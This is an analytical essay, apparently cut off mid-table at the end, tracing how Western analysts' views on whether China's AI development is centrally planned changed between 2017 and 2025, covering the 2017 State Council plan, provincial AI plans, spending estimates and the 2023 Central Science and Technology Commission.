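# How Western views on whether China's AI development is centrally planned shifted, 2017–2025

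## The 2017 plan and its reading as a master strategy

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many Western readers took it for a master strategy run from Beijing. From 2018 a number of China specialists countered that local governments, ministries and private companies were pursuing their own interests under loose central guidance. Two of the plan's three deadlines have since passed, and the debate continues. In *China scaling AI like platform company*, Yang and Zhang (2026) argue that the Chinese government behaves less like a central planner than like a platform company, which structures markets and has firms compete in them.

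China's AI development would be centrally planned in the full sense if the central government chose the goals, allocated the money and directed the people who do the work. A government can easily do one of these without the others, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from writers who drew conclusions about money or work from evidence about goals. "Western" here means mainly analysts, officials and executives working in the United States and Europe, whatever their nationality.

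China's Communist Party leadership stands above the State Council, which oversees the ministries in Beijing. Below the central government are the provinces, along with a few large cities such as Shanghai and Tianjin that have the rank of provinces, and then ordinary cities and counties. State Council plans usually give a general direction and little detail, and ministries and local governments then work out the concrete measures, according to *AI Politics Is Local* from DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reports that local governments' share of China's public spending on science and technology rose from 48 per cent in 2007–2011 to 59 per cent in 2015–2016, so spending by "the Chinese state" is often spending by a province or a city.

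### What the State Council wrote

An English version of the plan appeared within two weeks. In *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), the plan has three deadlines, each with a goal for the technology and targets for the size of the industry.

| Deadline | Goal for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "in step with globally advanced levels" | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
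| 2025 | "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level" | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | "world-leading levels" overall, with China "the world's primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The targets in yuan are for the value of what the core AI industry produces, not for government spending. The core AI industry is the official category for firms whose main product is AI. It stood at 68.6 billion yuan in 2018, according to Xinhua Silk Road, a service of the state news agency, so it had to more than double in two years to reach the first target.

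Most of the document is a long list of tasks. It begins with eight fields of basic theory, including brain-inspired and quantum computing, and eight groups of key technologies. It goes on to smart farms, courts that use AI to analyse cases, care for the elderly, pollution monitoring, military command, programming lessons in schools, and a social credit system that combines AI with blockchain. Few of the tasks come with a number or a date. The drafters left it to later implementation plans to name the responsible units and set schedules. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued its own three-year action plan, which Triolo and Kania (2018) put into English in *Translation*. It set numerical targets. By 2020, for example, Chinese speech recognition was to reach an average accuracy of 96 per cent, and machine translation between Chinese and English was to exceed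 85 per cent.

The State Council's 2017 plan was vague about money. It promises financial support "guided by the financial administration and dominated by the market", drawn from existing public funds, venture capital, angel investors and partnerships between government and private capital, but gives no total for any of them. One of its four basic principles, "Market-Dominant", leaves the choice of technical direction largely to companies. Another refers to the capacity of the socialist system "to concentrate forces to do major undertakings". The plan can therefore be quoted in support of either a market-led or a state-directed reading.

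The arrangements for implementing the plan are modest compared with its goals. A leading small group, one of the committees through which China's top leadership coordinates policy, was to oversee the plan, and a new AI Plan Implementation Office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology was to carry it forward, with annual assessments and an advisory committee. The passage on organisation mentions no budget for the office and no power over provinces or companies. The text is therefore good evidence that the central government set the goals, but weak evidence about who would pay. It suggests that mostly companies, universities and research institutes would do the work.

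### How targets became forecasts

In November 2017, Eric Schmidt gave a much shorter version to an audience from government, industry and universities at a summit on AI and security. He was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired a board that advised the US Defense Department on innovation, but he spoke in a personal capacity. Asked about China, Schmidt (2017), in *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, answered that he had read the Chinese strategy and that it was "pretty simple". He said China would have caught up by 2020, would be "better than us" by 2025, and by 2030 would "dominate the industries of AI".

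This is a fair paraphrase of the 2020 target but not of the 2025 one. The State Council hoped that by 2025 China would reach a world-leading level in *some* technologies and applications, and its targets did not compare China with the United States. The paraphrase of the 2030 target is closer, although being the primary centre of innovation in a field falls short of dominating its industries.

Schmidt also treated a target as a forecast. Readers can learn from a government's eight-year goals what it wants, and perhaps what its officials will get credit for, but much less about where the country will be. The English translation made this mistake easy because it puts many of the goals in the future tense ("By 2020 China will have achieved important progress"). Schmidt kept that tense and told the audience that the Chinese government itself had said so.

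Schmidt's own forecast was milder. Asked by an audience member how likely the United States was to remain the dominant player in five years, he assumed that it would keep its lead while China caught up extremely quickly, so that the two might end at about the same level. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. That puts parity at around 2022, with no date for a Chinese lead. Later in the session, a questioner from the State Department reminded Schmidt of having said that China "will be ahead of us by 2020". Schmidt had not said this, but he did not correct the questioner. In under an hour, a Chinese hope of drawing level with the advanced countries had become an American prediction that China would be ahead within three years.

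Schmidt wanted an American national strategy and complained that the United States had none. He compared the moment to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 led to the creation of NASA. He called for more federal money for basic research, which the Trump administration's budget proposed to cut. He also called for immigration rules that would admit computer scientists from countries such as Iran, and said he wanted them working for Google. He advised Americans to do more of what they already did well rather than copy Beijing.

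Schmidt's argument needed the Chinese targets to be believable, but it didn't depend on Chinese AI being centrally planned, and he said almost nothing about whether it was. As evidence of China's strength, he noted that Chinese programmers won coding contests and that the country's leading computer scientists had gone to Wuzhen to watch Google's AlphaGo program beat the world's best Go player. The Chinese company among the three he named as leading the field was Baidu, a private firm. All of this concerned talent, yet a listener could easily have come away thinking that the government had set a timetable and the industry would now keep to it.

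Gregory Allen, who had helped prepare the transcript of Schmidt's remarks, took the argument further a month later in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, a post on a blog of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He wrote that China had announced it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025, five years earlier than the plan's general goal. Allen acknowledged that Beijing had published no funding total, but thought it already clear that the figure was in the billions. He likened the rollout to that of a 2014 semiconductor plan, to which China ultimately allocated $150 billion over ten years. That may have been a reasonable guess about Chinese habits, but it used a figure from another industry in place of one the plan did not contain.

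### Central planning, with the provinces already moving

In August 2017, before Schmidt spoke, Lorand Laskai, a research associate at the Council on Foreign Relations, published *Beijing's AI Strategy: Old-School Central Planning with a Futuristic Twist*. Laskai saw in the plan the familiar tools of centrally guided development: industrial parks, pressure on companies in every sector to adopt AI, and a reorientation of the education system. In his view, the Chinese government was betting that a central push could bring together more resources and larger projects than any other government could manage.

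The body of the essay is more doubtful than its subtitle. Laskai found few concrete steps in the plan and described it mainly as a signal to officials that the leadership regarded AI as a priority. He then pointed out that most of them must have known this already, since ministries, provinces and big cities such as Shanghai and Tianjin had announced their own AI policies. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, the three largest Chinese internet companies, were also investing heavily, and companies were "responding, if not already leading the way".

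Laskai thought the plan was published partly for bureaucratic reasons. The Ministry of Science and Technology wanted to recover its authority over high technology from other ministries and from the national academies of science and engineering, and the new implementation office gave it a say. Laskai expected this to do some harm by adding a layer of officials with competing aims. He still thought the plan might succeed, because AI, like electricity, would need a concerted push to spread through society, and China was committing resources to one. The essay already contained much of what critics later argued against the top-down reading, although its subtitle alone could be cited in support of that reading.

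### The reading settles

It is hard to measure how widely Western observers shared the top-down reading, because most of the people who describe it as common oppose it. Nesta's *Promoting nationally acting locally* says that many took the plan to mean China was "planning its way to AI supremacy from the top down". Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist who rejects the reading, cites seven publications from 2018 to 2020 that label China's approach top-down. These show that others did hold the view Zeng rejects, but not how common it was.

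Analysts at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, held a more cautious version of this view. In April 2018, Zenglein and Kärnfelt reported in *MERICS Economic Indicators* that the "top-down approach" had gained particular momentum in AI. They cited plans for the industry from eighteen provinces and municipalities, whose combined targets were well above the national ones. Ives and Holzmann, also writing for MERICS in 2018, concluded in a passage quoted by Zeng (2020) in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* that the approach "mobilizes massive amounts of capital and labor" for a chosen goal and accepts some waste. The MERICS analysts knew that local governments were doing much of the work, but they took the rush of local plans as a sign that the centre's orders were being carried out. However, provinces competing with one another for investment could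 equally have set targets that far exceeded the national ones.

Amy Webb, a professor at New York University's business school, made the case much more strongly in *China and the AI Edge*, an excerpt from her 2019 book *The Big Nine*. She described a "unified march" that had put China dangerously far ahead of the West, with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent closely tied to the government. Most of the evidence in the excerpt concerns surveillance. In the city of Rongcheng, each of 740,000 adults starts with 1,000 points in a social credit scheme and gains or loses points based on their conduct, and a system called Police Cloud tracks government critics and ethnic minorities. Such cases, if Webb describes them correctly, show that the state uses AI to control people, but not who decided what Chinese companies would research or who paid for it. Webb also quoted Xi Jinping, China's president, on concentrating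 the nation's efforts in science and technology, which is better evidence of central ambitions. She also claimed that Xi rejects market economies, which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 plan's inclusion of "Market-Dominant" among its basic principles.

### Doubts from the first fortnight

A more cautious reading was already available in English. On 1 August 2017, the day their translation came out, the translators published a three-part commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), in which they disagreed with one another. Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands wrote about the plan's goals. He noted that the American moon landing had one clear objective, whereas the Chinese plan looked "rather like a Santa's list", with little indication of how to achieve any of it except by spending money. (Matt Sheehan would later call the plan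 a "wish list".) He thought some passages were there only to satisfy parts of the bureaucracy. Creemers did see a legacy of central planning in the way Chinese officials reason, from one fundamental problem down through layers of smaller ones. He also warned against dismissing the plan as paperwork, since drafting it had taken political capital and considerable resources would follow.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group and Graham Webster of Yale Law School expected the government to invest heavily in research. But they thought government scientists and planners were unlikely to lead in any substantive way, because private companies held the data and could pay for the best people. Like Laskai a little later, they saw the plan as partly the work of a science ministry that was losing influence and using AI to stay relevant. Triolo and Webster had no doubt that China would be among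 the world leaders in several applications by 2030, "though it may not be a government plan that makes the difference". Discussions of the plan's timetables overlooked that reaching the 2030 goal would not by itself prove that the plan was the cause.

Elsa Kania, the fourth translator, took the plan most seriously as a programme. She found in it an "extensive and detailed agenda, with sustained focus and significant funding", and thought that China might surpass the United States. The agenda is extensive, but the translation she had just helped to produce gives no figure for funding. Her reference to significant funding was an expectation, a reasonable one given what China had spent on other technologies.

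Allen's view changed after he made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 to meet officials, military researchers and company executives. In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he wrote that prevailing American commentary on Chinese AI was far from what he had come to believe were the facts. He still believed China was ambitious, and now put total government spending in the tens of billions of dollars, again without a published total. But the only commitments he could cite in support came from regional governments, at least two of which had each pledged 100 billion yuan. He wrote that regional governments had the main responsibility for carrying out the central government's objectives.

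## What Ding, Sheehan and Zeng found in the local plans

Early in 2018, the doubts of the plan's translators grew into the fragmentation critique, the argument that competing local, ministerial and company interests drive Chinese AI. In *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), Matt Sheehan, then at MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, explained how such a system might work.

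### A wish list for mayors

Sheehan compared the 2017 plan with China's high-speed railways. The central government had spent some $360 billion on 13,670 miles of track in about a decade. Central officials designed the network, and state-owned companies did most of the building. The AI plan looked similar because the central government had again announced an ambitious goal, but private technology companies would do most of the work.

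In Sheehan's account, local officials start with the plan's list of "focus tasks", which takes up 6,704 words in English, compared with 530 for the strategic objectives. Most foreign readers concentrated on the objectives, but a mayor can do more with a task like smart parcel sorting or smart fisheries than with a goal of leading the world by 2030. The Communist Party evaluates and promotes local officials, and the State Council's endorsement of AI gave them a new way to stand out. An ambitious official would therefore search the list for something to deliver locally, then support it with subsidies, public contracts or demonstration projects.

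One district branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras. An economic development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into a venture capital fund for AI and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved in. Such spending gives private companies customers and data. The central government hoped that enough of it would achieve the headline goals.

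The claim about promotion is the weakest part of this explanation. Sheehan acknowledged that the criteria for judging officials are not public, and he named no official whose career AI had helped. He also did not say when the Nanjing zone made its offer, so the example shows that local money went into AI but not that the plan prompted it. The phrase "wish list" also understates the central government's power under this mechanism. If the Party's leaders can reward a mayor for taking up AI, they can influence local policy even if they never choose a project.

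A later study, *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. It covers AI initiatives in eight large cities, including Nanjing, in 2017–2018, and concludes that China makes policy from the top down, while cities run experiments that may later spread to the whole country. The two accounts agree on nearly all the facts but differ on whether a city that experiments within a central policy is carrying out that policy or serving its own interests, though it can easily be doing both.

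Sheehan made exceptions for the effort to develop Chinese AI chips and for the plan's military directives, which he described as far more top-down. The Ministry of Science and Technology had also named a "national team" of four AI companies, although he thought the title mostly recognised firms that were already ahead. He expected local efforts to dwarf all of this but gave no figures, and central funding for chips was large. A month later, Ding (2018) reported in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that the national fund for integrated circuits had raised more than $20 billion, although that money was for semiconductors of every kind.

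Sheehan predicted that the system would lead to tens of billions of dollars in waste and corruption. He thought local spending would do more to spread existing technology than to produce scientific breakthroughs.

### Rivals inside the central government

Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out to correct four "myths" about Chinese AI, including that China's approach is "top-down and monolithic". Ding accepted that the central government had an important guiding role, but argued that ministries, companies, university laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests.

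Ding's best-known example is Tianjin, which announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry a month before the State Council published its plan. But he also wrote that the national focus on AI was already widely known, so Tianjin may still have been following the central government. In February 2017 the central government had added AI to its list of "megaprojects", a status that brings substantial research money.

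Ding also found signs of a struggle among the central agencies. A three-year AI plan issued in 2016 had put four of them in charge of advancing the industry: the Cyberspace Administration, the science ministry, the industry ministry, and the National Development and Reform Commission (the main economic planning ministry). The State Council's 2017 plan placed the new implementation office under the science ministry and did not mention the other three. The industry ministry issued its own action plan that December. By the time the office was formally set up, fifteen agencies were involved.

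The evidence for this rivalry is indirect. Ding inferred it from which agencies the documents name, and from Laskai's earlier reading of the plan as a bid for authority by the science ministry. He called this "some evidence" of infighting and cited a precedent from the early 2000s, when some 2,000 officials, researchers and managers drafted a national science plan. Their quarrels became public, and prominent Chinese scientists criticised the draft in the journal *Nature*. If Ding was right about AI, the approach was not monolithic, but it could still have been top-down, since all four rival agencies belonged to the central government.

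### Twenty plans before the national one

Jinghan Zeng took the argument furthest. He drew on fragmented authoritarianism, a thesis that scholars of Chinese politics have developed since the 1980s, which holds that policy comes from bargaining among ministries and levels of government, not just from command. Since the market reforms of the late 1970s, local governments have been mainly responsible for growth in their own areas. They compete for investment and skilled workers, and central leaders often use vague slogans that each locality can adapt. Zeng concluded that the 2017 plan was one of these slogans, and that the central government had merely raised existing local initiatives to the national level.

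The main evidence is a count by Yiou, a Chinese research firm. Ten provinces issued eleven AI plans in 2015, and seven issued nine in 2016. Some provinces issued plans in both years, so the total before 2017 was twenty plans from fourteen provinces. All fourteen issued further plans after the State Council's, and Zeng found that many of these merely continued or modified the old ones. He called this "old wine in a new bottle", meaning that a province relabelled its existing work to attract central support.

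The count shows that AI planning began before the State Council's plan of July 2017. It is much weaker evidence that policy began with local governments, because the central government was also active in those years. In May 2015 it launched Made in China 2025, a programme to upgrade manufacturing, and in the same year Internet Plus, a programme to spread internet technology through the economy. Its 2016 plan for emerging industries ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks. Zeng's own example of an early starter, Guangdong, announced a plan for "intelligent manufacturing" in February 2016, nine months after Made in China 2025.

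Zeng replies that the earliest provincial plans date from 2009, before almost all the central agencies' AI plans. But the further back the count goes, the more it depends on what qualifies as an AI plan. Settling the matter would require tracing where the ideas in each local plan came from, which a count of plans by year doesn't show.

### Adding up the targets

Zeng's other main piece of evidence is the sum of the targets that eleven provinces and province-level cities had set for their core AI industries in 2020. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh later repeated the calculation with thirteen in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2024).

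| Core AI industry target for 2020 (billion yuan) | Zeng | Khanal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 100 | 100 |
| Beijing (city) | 50 | 112 (estimated) |
| Guangdong | 50 | 50 |
| Sichuan | 50 | 50 |
| Zhejiang | 50 | 34 (estimated) |
| Chongqing | – | 34 (estimated) |
| Anhui | 15 | 15 |
| Hunan | 10 | 8 |
| Hubei | – | 10 (estimated) |
| Liaoning | 6 | 6 |
| Jilin | 5 | 5 |
| Heilongjiang | 5 | 5 |
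| Guangxi | 3 | 3 |
| **Sum** | **344** | **432** |
| **National target** | **150** | **150** |

Zeng's list covers only eleven of China's 31 provincial units, but their targets add up to 2.3 times the national figure. Shanghai and Sichuan alone would have met the national target. The exact ratio is uncertain, however. Hunan's target in Zeng's list was for 2021 and Zhejiang's for 2022, and without them the sum falls to 284 billion. Khanal and colleagues estimated four of their figures from later targets, and Shanghai used a different category, "important AI industry". Leaving out all five reduces their total from 432 billion to 142 billion, which is still almost the whole national target from just eight provinces.

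The targets were also unrealistic. One widely cited estimate put the core industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019, and most forecasts for 2020 were well below 150 billion. Zeng sees the overshoot as a sign of disorderly competition and weak coordination. He is right that the central government cannot have divided 150 billion yuan among the provinces and held them to their shares, as a planner in the full sense would have.

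However, a strong central signal would produce the same overshoot. Officials who believe their superiors want AI have a reason to promise more than the neighbouring province. The MERICS analysts had interpreted the rush of local plans in roughly this way in 2018. The overshoot is therefore evidence against central allocation, but it is little help in judging whether the centre's wishes mattered.

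In a footnote, Zeng cites a Chinese university expert, interviewed in 2020, who saw no reason to fuss over the figures because "unlike poverty alleviation tasks, there is no pass line" for AI. By this account, the central government could set binding targets for local officials but had not done so for the AI industry.

### What the provinces wrote after 2017

Khanal and colleagues tested the argument on a larger set of 580 provincial policy documents from 2017 to 2022 with "artificial intelligence" in their titles. They also checked which provinces had issued a long-term AI plan that cited the national one. By May 2023, 24 of the 31 had done so. The city of Beijing was the last of them and took almost six years. Hebei and Xinjiang were among the seven that had not. Most provinces therefore responded to the State Council, but hardly as they would have to an order with a deadline.

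The provinces also gave different reasons for their plans than the central government did. The national plan mentions international competition or competitiveness 14 times and national security 8 times, while all the provincial plans together mention them 11 and 4 times. Anhui justified its plan partly by pointing out that other provinces already had one. Provincial documents emphasize applications and companies far more than the basic theory that the State Council wanted. Khanal and colleagues conclude that China's approach is not a coherent, well-coordinated national effort.

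Their findings support Zeng on motives more than on origins. The documents date from 2017 onwards, so they cannot show whether the national plan grew out of local ones. The word counts need some caution, since provincial governments do not run foreign or defence policy and would have little reason to discuss either. Some of the evidence also counts against Zeng. Richer and more capable provinces tended to take longer over their plans, and Khanal and colleagues suspect that some of the quicker governments copied central policy to show loyalty.

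*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) suggests that changes in policy direction come mainly from the central government. It used software to compare pairs of related Chinese AI-policy documents from 1980 to 2024 and judge whether the policy had changed direction. It found a change in 9.7 per cent of the pairs at national level, 7.6 per cent at ministerial level and 1.6 per cent at provincial level. This fits poorly with Zeng's account, in which provinces lead and the central government follows. Provinces differed widely, though. The rate was 15.5 per cent in Anhui, which is above the national rate, and 0.5 per cent in Jilin. The measure also covers only the wording of policy, and a province can change what it funds without changing that wording.

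### Readers in Washington

Scholars took up the critique. Zeng built on Ding's and Sheehan's work, and Khanal and colleagues adopted Ding's description of provinces pursuing their own interests. The critique had less influence at the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for the US Congress.

On 26 April 2018, about a month after Ding's report, Hoadley and Lucas (2018) told Congress in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* that China's investment in AI would match the best in the world by 2030, backed by more than $150 billion of government money. They cited the English translation of the 2017 plan, which contains no such sum. The plan's target for the core AI industry in 2030 was 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion, so they had almost certainly mistaken a target for companies' output for government spending. They also put the US Defense Department's unclassified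 spending on AI in 2016 at just over $600 million, so a member of Congress who compared the two figures would have had good reason for alarm.

In July 2018 an American air force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, estimated that spending on AI systems in China was $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that the money came from the government or was for research, but commentators often assumed both.

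In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Acharya and Arnold, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tried to find out what the government had actually spent. They began with the finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which cover central and local government and show 436.7 billion yuan for civilian research and development. To estimate how much of it went to AI, they looked at two programmes that publish descriptions of their projects.

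For basic research, Acharya and Arnold used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, of which AI made up 1 to 3 per cent. For applied research and development, they read 40 funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, which described 594 projects. Only 22 counted as AI under a strict definition and 85 under a generous one, and they estimated AI's share of the money at 3 to 10 per cent. They then added a rough guess for military research, based on science spending that the ministry had not itemised. The total came to between 13.5 and 57.5 billion yuan, or $2.0 to $8.4 billion.

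Acharya and Arnold had only low to moderate confidence in their central estimate of a few billion dollars. They were more confident in ruling out tens of billions a year, which would have required much more extreme assumptions. The military figure was the weakest part of the estimate. CSET researchers later examined more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts and found that China's armed forces might be spending as much on AI as the American ones, or more, the South China Morning Post reported. On the 2018 figures, Chinese public spending on AI research was of the same order as what the US government planned for 2020. It was well below the 148 billion yuan that China's AI industry raised in financing in 2018, by one count Zeng cites. That financing pays for much besides research, however, and may include some state money.

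The estimate left out government guidance funds, which governments or state-owned companies set up to steer capital into favoured industries. Acharya and Arnold judged that these had put at most a few billion dollars into AI businesses in 2018. Local governments had created most of the funds, which often failed to raise the sums they announced. By late 2018 guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets. This weakens the evidence on both sides of the debate, because Tianjin's $5 billion was also an announced sum. Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) wrote in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* that it was unclear how much of the planned money was being spent, or who was providing it.

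The November 2020 version of the Congressional Research Service's briefing to Congress, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, no longer includes the claim about $150 billion in government funding. It instead gives the target of a core industry worth 150 billion yuan, about $21.7 billion, by 2020, with a footnote explaining that this is the industry's "aspirational total value". But it still describes China's 2030 goal as world-leading levels of AI "investment", while the plan refers to theories, technologies and applications.

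The general picture did not change either. In 2018 Hoadley and Lucas wrote that "most analysts" saw China's unified effort as a unique advantage over the United States, though many also saw inefficiency and corruption in how the government managed its funding. According to the 2020 version, most analysts still saw an advantage in the effort, which it now called "unified, whole-of-government". Anyone could check the funding figure against the translated plan, but the claim about analysts was harder to correct because neither version names any of them.

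## Claims of renewed central control after 2023

In November 2020 Chinese regulators blocked a public share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. They later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi, two days after it raised $4.4 billion in New York (DigiChina 2025). These cases made the fragmentation critique seem outdated.

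*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) places these cases in a "Crackdown Era" that lasted from 2020 to late 2022. Sheehan was one of the original fragmentation critics. State bodies also acquired board seats at some technology companies, and the government wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. The Cyberspace Administration, which began by policing online content, became the main AI regulator. Its March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms pushed platforms to let users switch off personalised feeds and created a compulsory register of algorithms. Other provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce.

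The crackdown showed that the central government could restrain China's largest private companies. To plan what those companies invent, officials would also have to choose research projects, fund them and judge the results. Fines and cancelled share sales do none of this, although a founder who has seen a rival punished this way may well be more attentive to official wishes.

### The new commission

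In March 2023 China's parliament passed a reorganisation that put the Communist Party, rather than the State Council, in charge of science policy. CSET's English translation, *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), lists the powers of the new Central Science and Technology Commission. The commission deliberates on national strategies, plans and policies for science, and decides on strategic tasks and major research projects. It also coordinates the national laboratories and the joint development of civilian and military technology. Qian's *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (2023) explains that the commission reports directly to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership.

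The main committees that the commission replaced had belonged to the State Council and mostly coordinated the work of others. The commission can make policy and issue regulations in its own name. Naughton, Cheung and colleagues expected even the State Council to adjust to its decisions in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (2023). They compared it to a 1962 Party commission that oversaw the development of China's nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. That body, led by Premier Zhou Enlai, coordinated 26 ministries and 900 other organisations. The leadership chose the products, assembled the best people and supplied almost unlimited resources, which is central planning in the full sense.

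The new commission has a much less focused job. Naughton and colleagues described scores of priority technologies, perhaps fifty national research consortia and hundreds of local ones. Zhejiang province alone planned to organise fifty between 2023 and 2027. One national consortium, for high-frequency devices made of the semiconductor gallium nitride, had 21 members led by a state-owned electronics group, and only two of its eleven companies were private. But Li Zhe, a Chinese science-policy researcher they cite, thought this method was generally unsuitable for open-ended basic research or for technology that companies develop to compete in the market. Most commercial AI is technology of the latter kind.

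The Ministry of Science and Technology, which had been in charge of carrying out the 2017 plan, now also runs the commission's office. It gave up direct management of research projects and lost the country's high-technology zones to the industry ministry, which Jeffrey Ding had seen as its rival over AI. CSET's summary calls the ministry "weakened", while Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* calls it "leaner but more powerful". Both descriptions could be right, since the ministry lost money and staff work but moved closer to the Party's leaders.

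Very little is public about how the commission has used its powers. A post on the science ministry's website on 17 July 2023 revealed its first meeting, but state media noticed the post only later, Zheng reported in the South China Morning Post. Naughton and colleagues expected Xi Jinping to be the chair, but in June 2024 it emerged that the director was a vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, a former materials researcher who had spent ten years as Xi's chief of staff. Ding still held the post in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). Cheung (2025) argues in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* that Xi still has the final say because the commission answers to him as head of the Party.

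Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, pieced together some of the commission's decisions from local and ministerial notices. The commission or its office had approved a laboratory for ultra-deep oil drilling in Xinjiang, a national "megaproject" on deep-earth exploration and mining, and rules for central funding of local science. These decisions show that it has power over projects and budgets. However, Goodrich found "almost no public reference" to the commission in connection with AI or semiconductors, though he was almost certain that it played a role out of public view.

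The strongest public link between the commission and AI that Cheung reports is a July 2024 interview with the science minister, Yin Hejun. Yin said that the new leadership arrangements had helped speed up work in strategic fields, including AI, quantum technology, biomedicine and new energy, but he did not mention a specific AI project. The commission has the authority to plan AI research, but the planning documented in published sources is for mines.

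### The search for a Chinese Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. According to The Washington Times (2024), the aim was to surpass anything China had created.

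The recommendation was for the United States and is not evidence that China had such a programme. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the commission also judged the two countries "neck and neck", with the lead depending on the technology. That judgement concerns results, which private companies could have achieved as easily as a state project. Like Schmidt in 2017, the commission used Chinese competition to argue for an American effort.

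In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025), a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, argued that China was pursuing AGI as a top-priority project of an "increasingly centralized technology planning apparatus". He cites a series of policy texts and institutions. The 2017 plan mentions theory for "general" AI among its research aims. In 2020 the city of Beijing set up an institute for AGI with support from two central ministries, and in 2023 it published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui province co-hosted a competition for AGI applications with more than 300 teams, and Shanghai announced a programme covering several subfields in April 2025. At the national level, Johnson cites a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry and the State Council's AI+ plan that August.

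This is good evidence that Chinese officials are interested in AGI, but the most explicit texts come from cities and provinces, and the national ones need more interpretation. Johnson argues that a 2018 speech by Xi to the Politburo presupposed an ambition to develop AGI, but acknowledges that Xi did not use the term. The industry ministry referred to "general large models". The Chinese word for "general", *tongyong*, also means "general-purpose", so in English a passage about versatile commercial models can look like one about matching the human mind. "Applied AGI" is Johnson's description of the AI+ plan's goals for AI agents and foundation models.

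Johnson cites no national budget for AGI and no central body in charge of it. Either could exist in secret, because the Party discloses little about its science commission. The local governments he describes fund institutes and competitions to attract companies, as Ding and Sheehan described in 2018. Johnson sees these governments as test beds for central objectives. His documents fit that reading, but they are equally consistent with local officials picking up a fashionable term before the State Council did.

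In May 2025 the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, described China's construction of AI infrastructure as a state-directed campaign. Infrastructure is easier to plan centrally than research, because a government can choose where to put data centres and supply the land and power. Even in infrastructure, though, a province sometimes acted before the central government. Guizhou, in the south-west, began developing cloud computing in 2011 and attracted companies such as Tencent with cheap electricity and land, according to *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025). The central government made Guizhou a hub of its national data-centre programme only about ten years later.

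In *China's AI Development Trajectory* (2025), an article in the *Journal of East Asia Security*, Bartley argued that Beijing could leave much of AI to local governments and the market as long as Chinese companies were able to buy the computer chips they needed abroad. In his account, American export controls on chips ended this, and since 2022 the Party has treated AI as a matter of national security and taken more direct control, which challenges the thesis of fragmented authoritarianism. But Bartley also rejected the picture of China as a single coordinated actor and settled on a "hybrid model", with central control over strategically vital technologies and local competition where economic growth matters most.

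Some of Bartley's evidence also supports critics of the top-down reading. He cites two ministerial documents that call for more coordination, but one, on data centres, dates from July 2021, before the shift it is supposed to illustrate. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticised local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries, and officials for using ambitious projects to seek promotion. Xi evidently wanted more control, but he was also complaining that, eight years after the 2017 plan, local officials still behaved much as Sheehan had predicted.

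The evidence of central control is stronger for chips, though Sheehan had already treated them as an exception in 2018. The central government wanted China to meet 70 per cent of its own chip demand by 2025, but estimates for 2024 put the figure at 30 per cent. The government could set a target and direct money towards it without achieving it. It could also treat AI as a security matter without commanding its development. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government used the language of security to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. This implies that it could not take their cooperation for granted.

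### Rules that companies helped to soften

Singer and Sheehan see China alternating between tighter and looser control rather than moving steadily towards control. In their account, China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy can bear it, and loosen it when they feel behind.

| Era | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy towards AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
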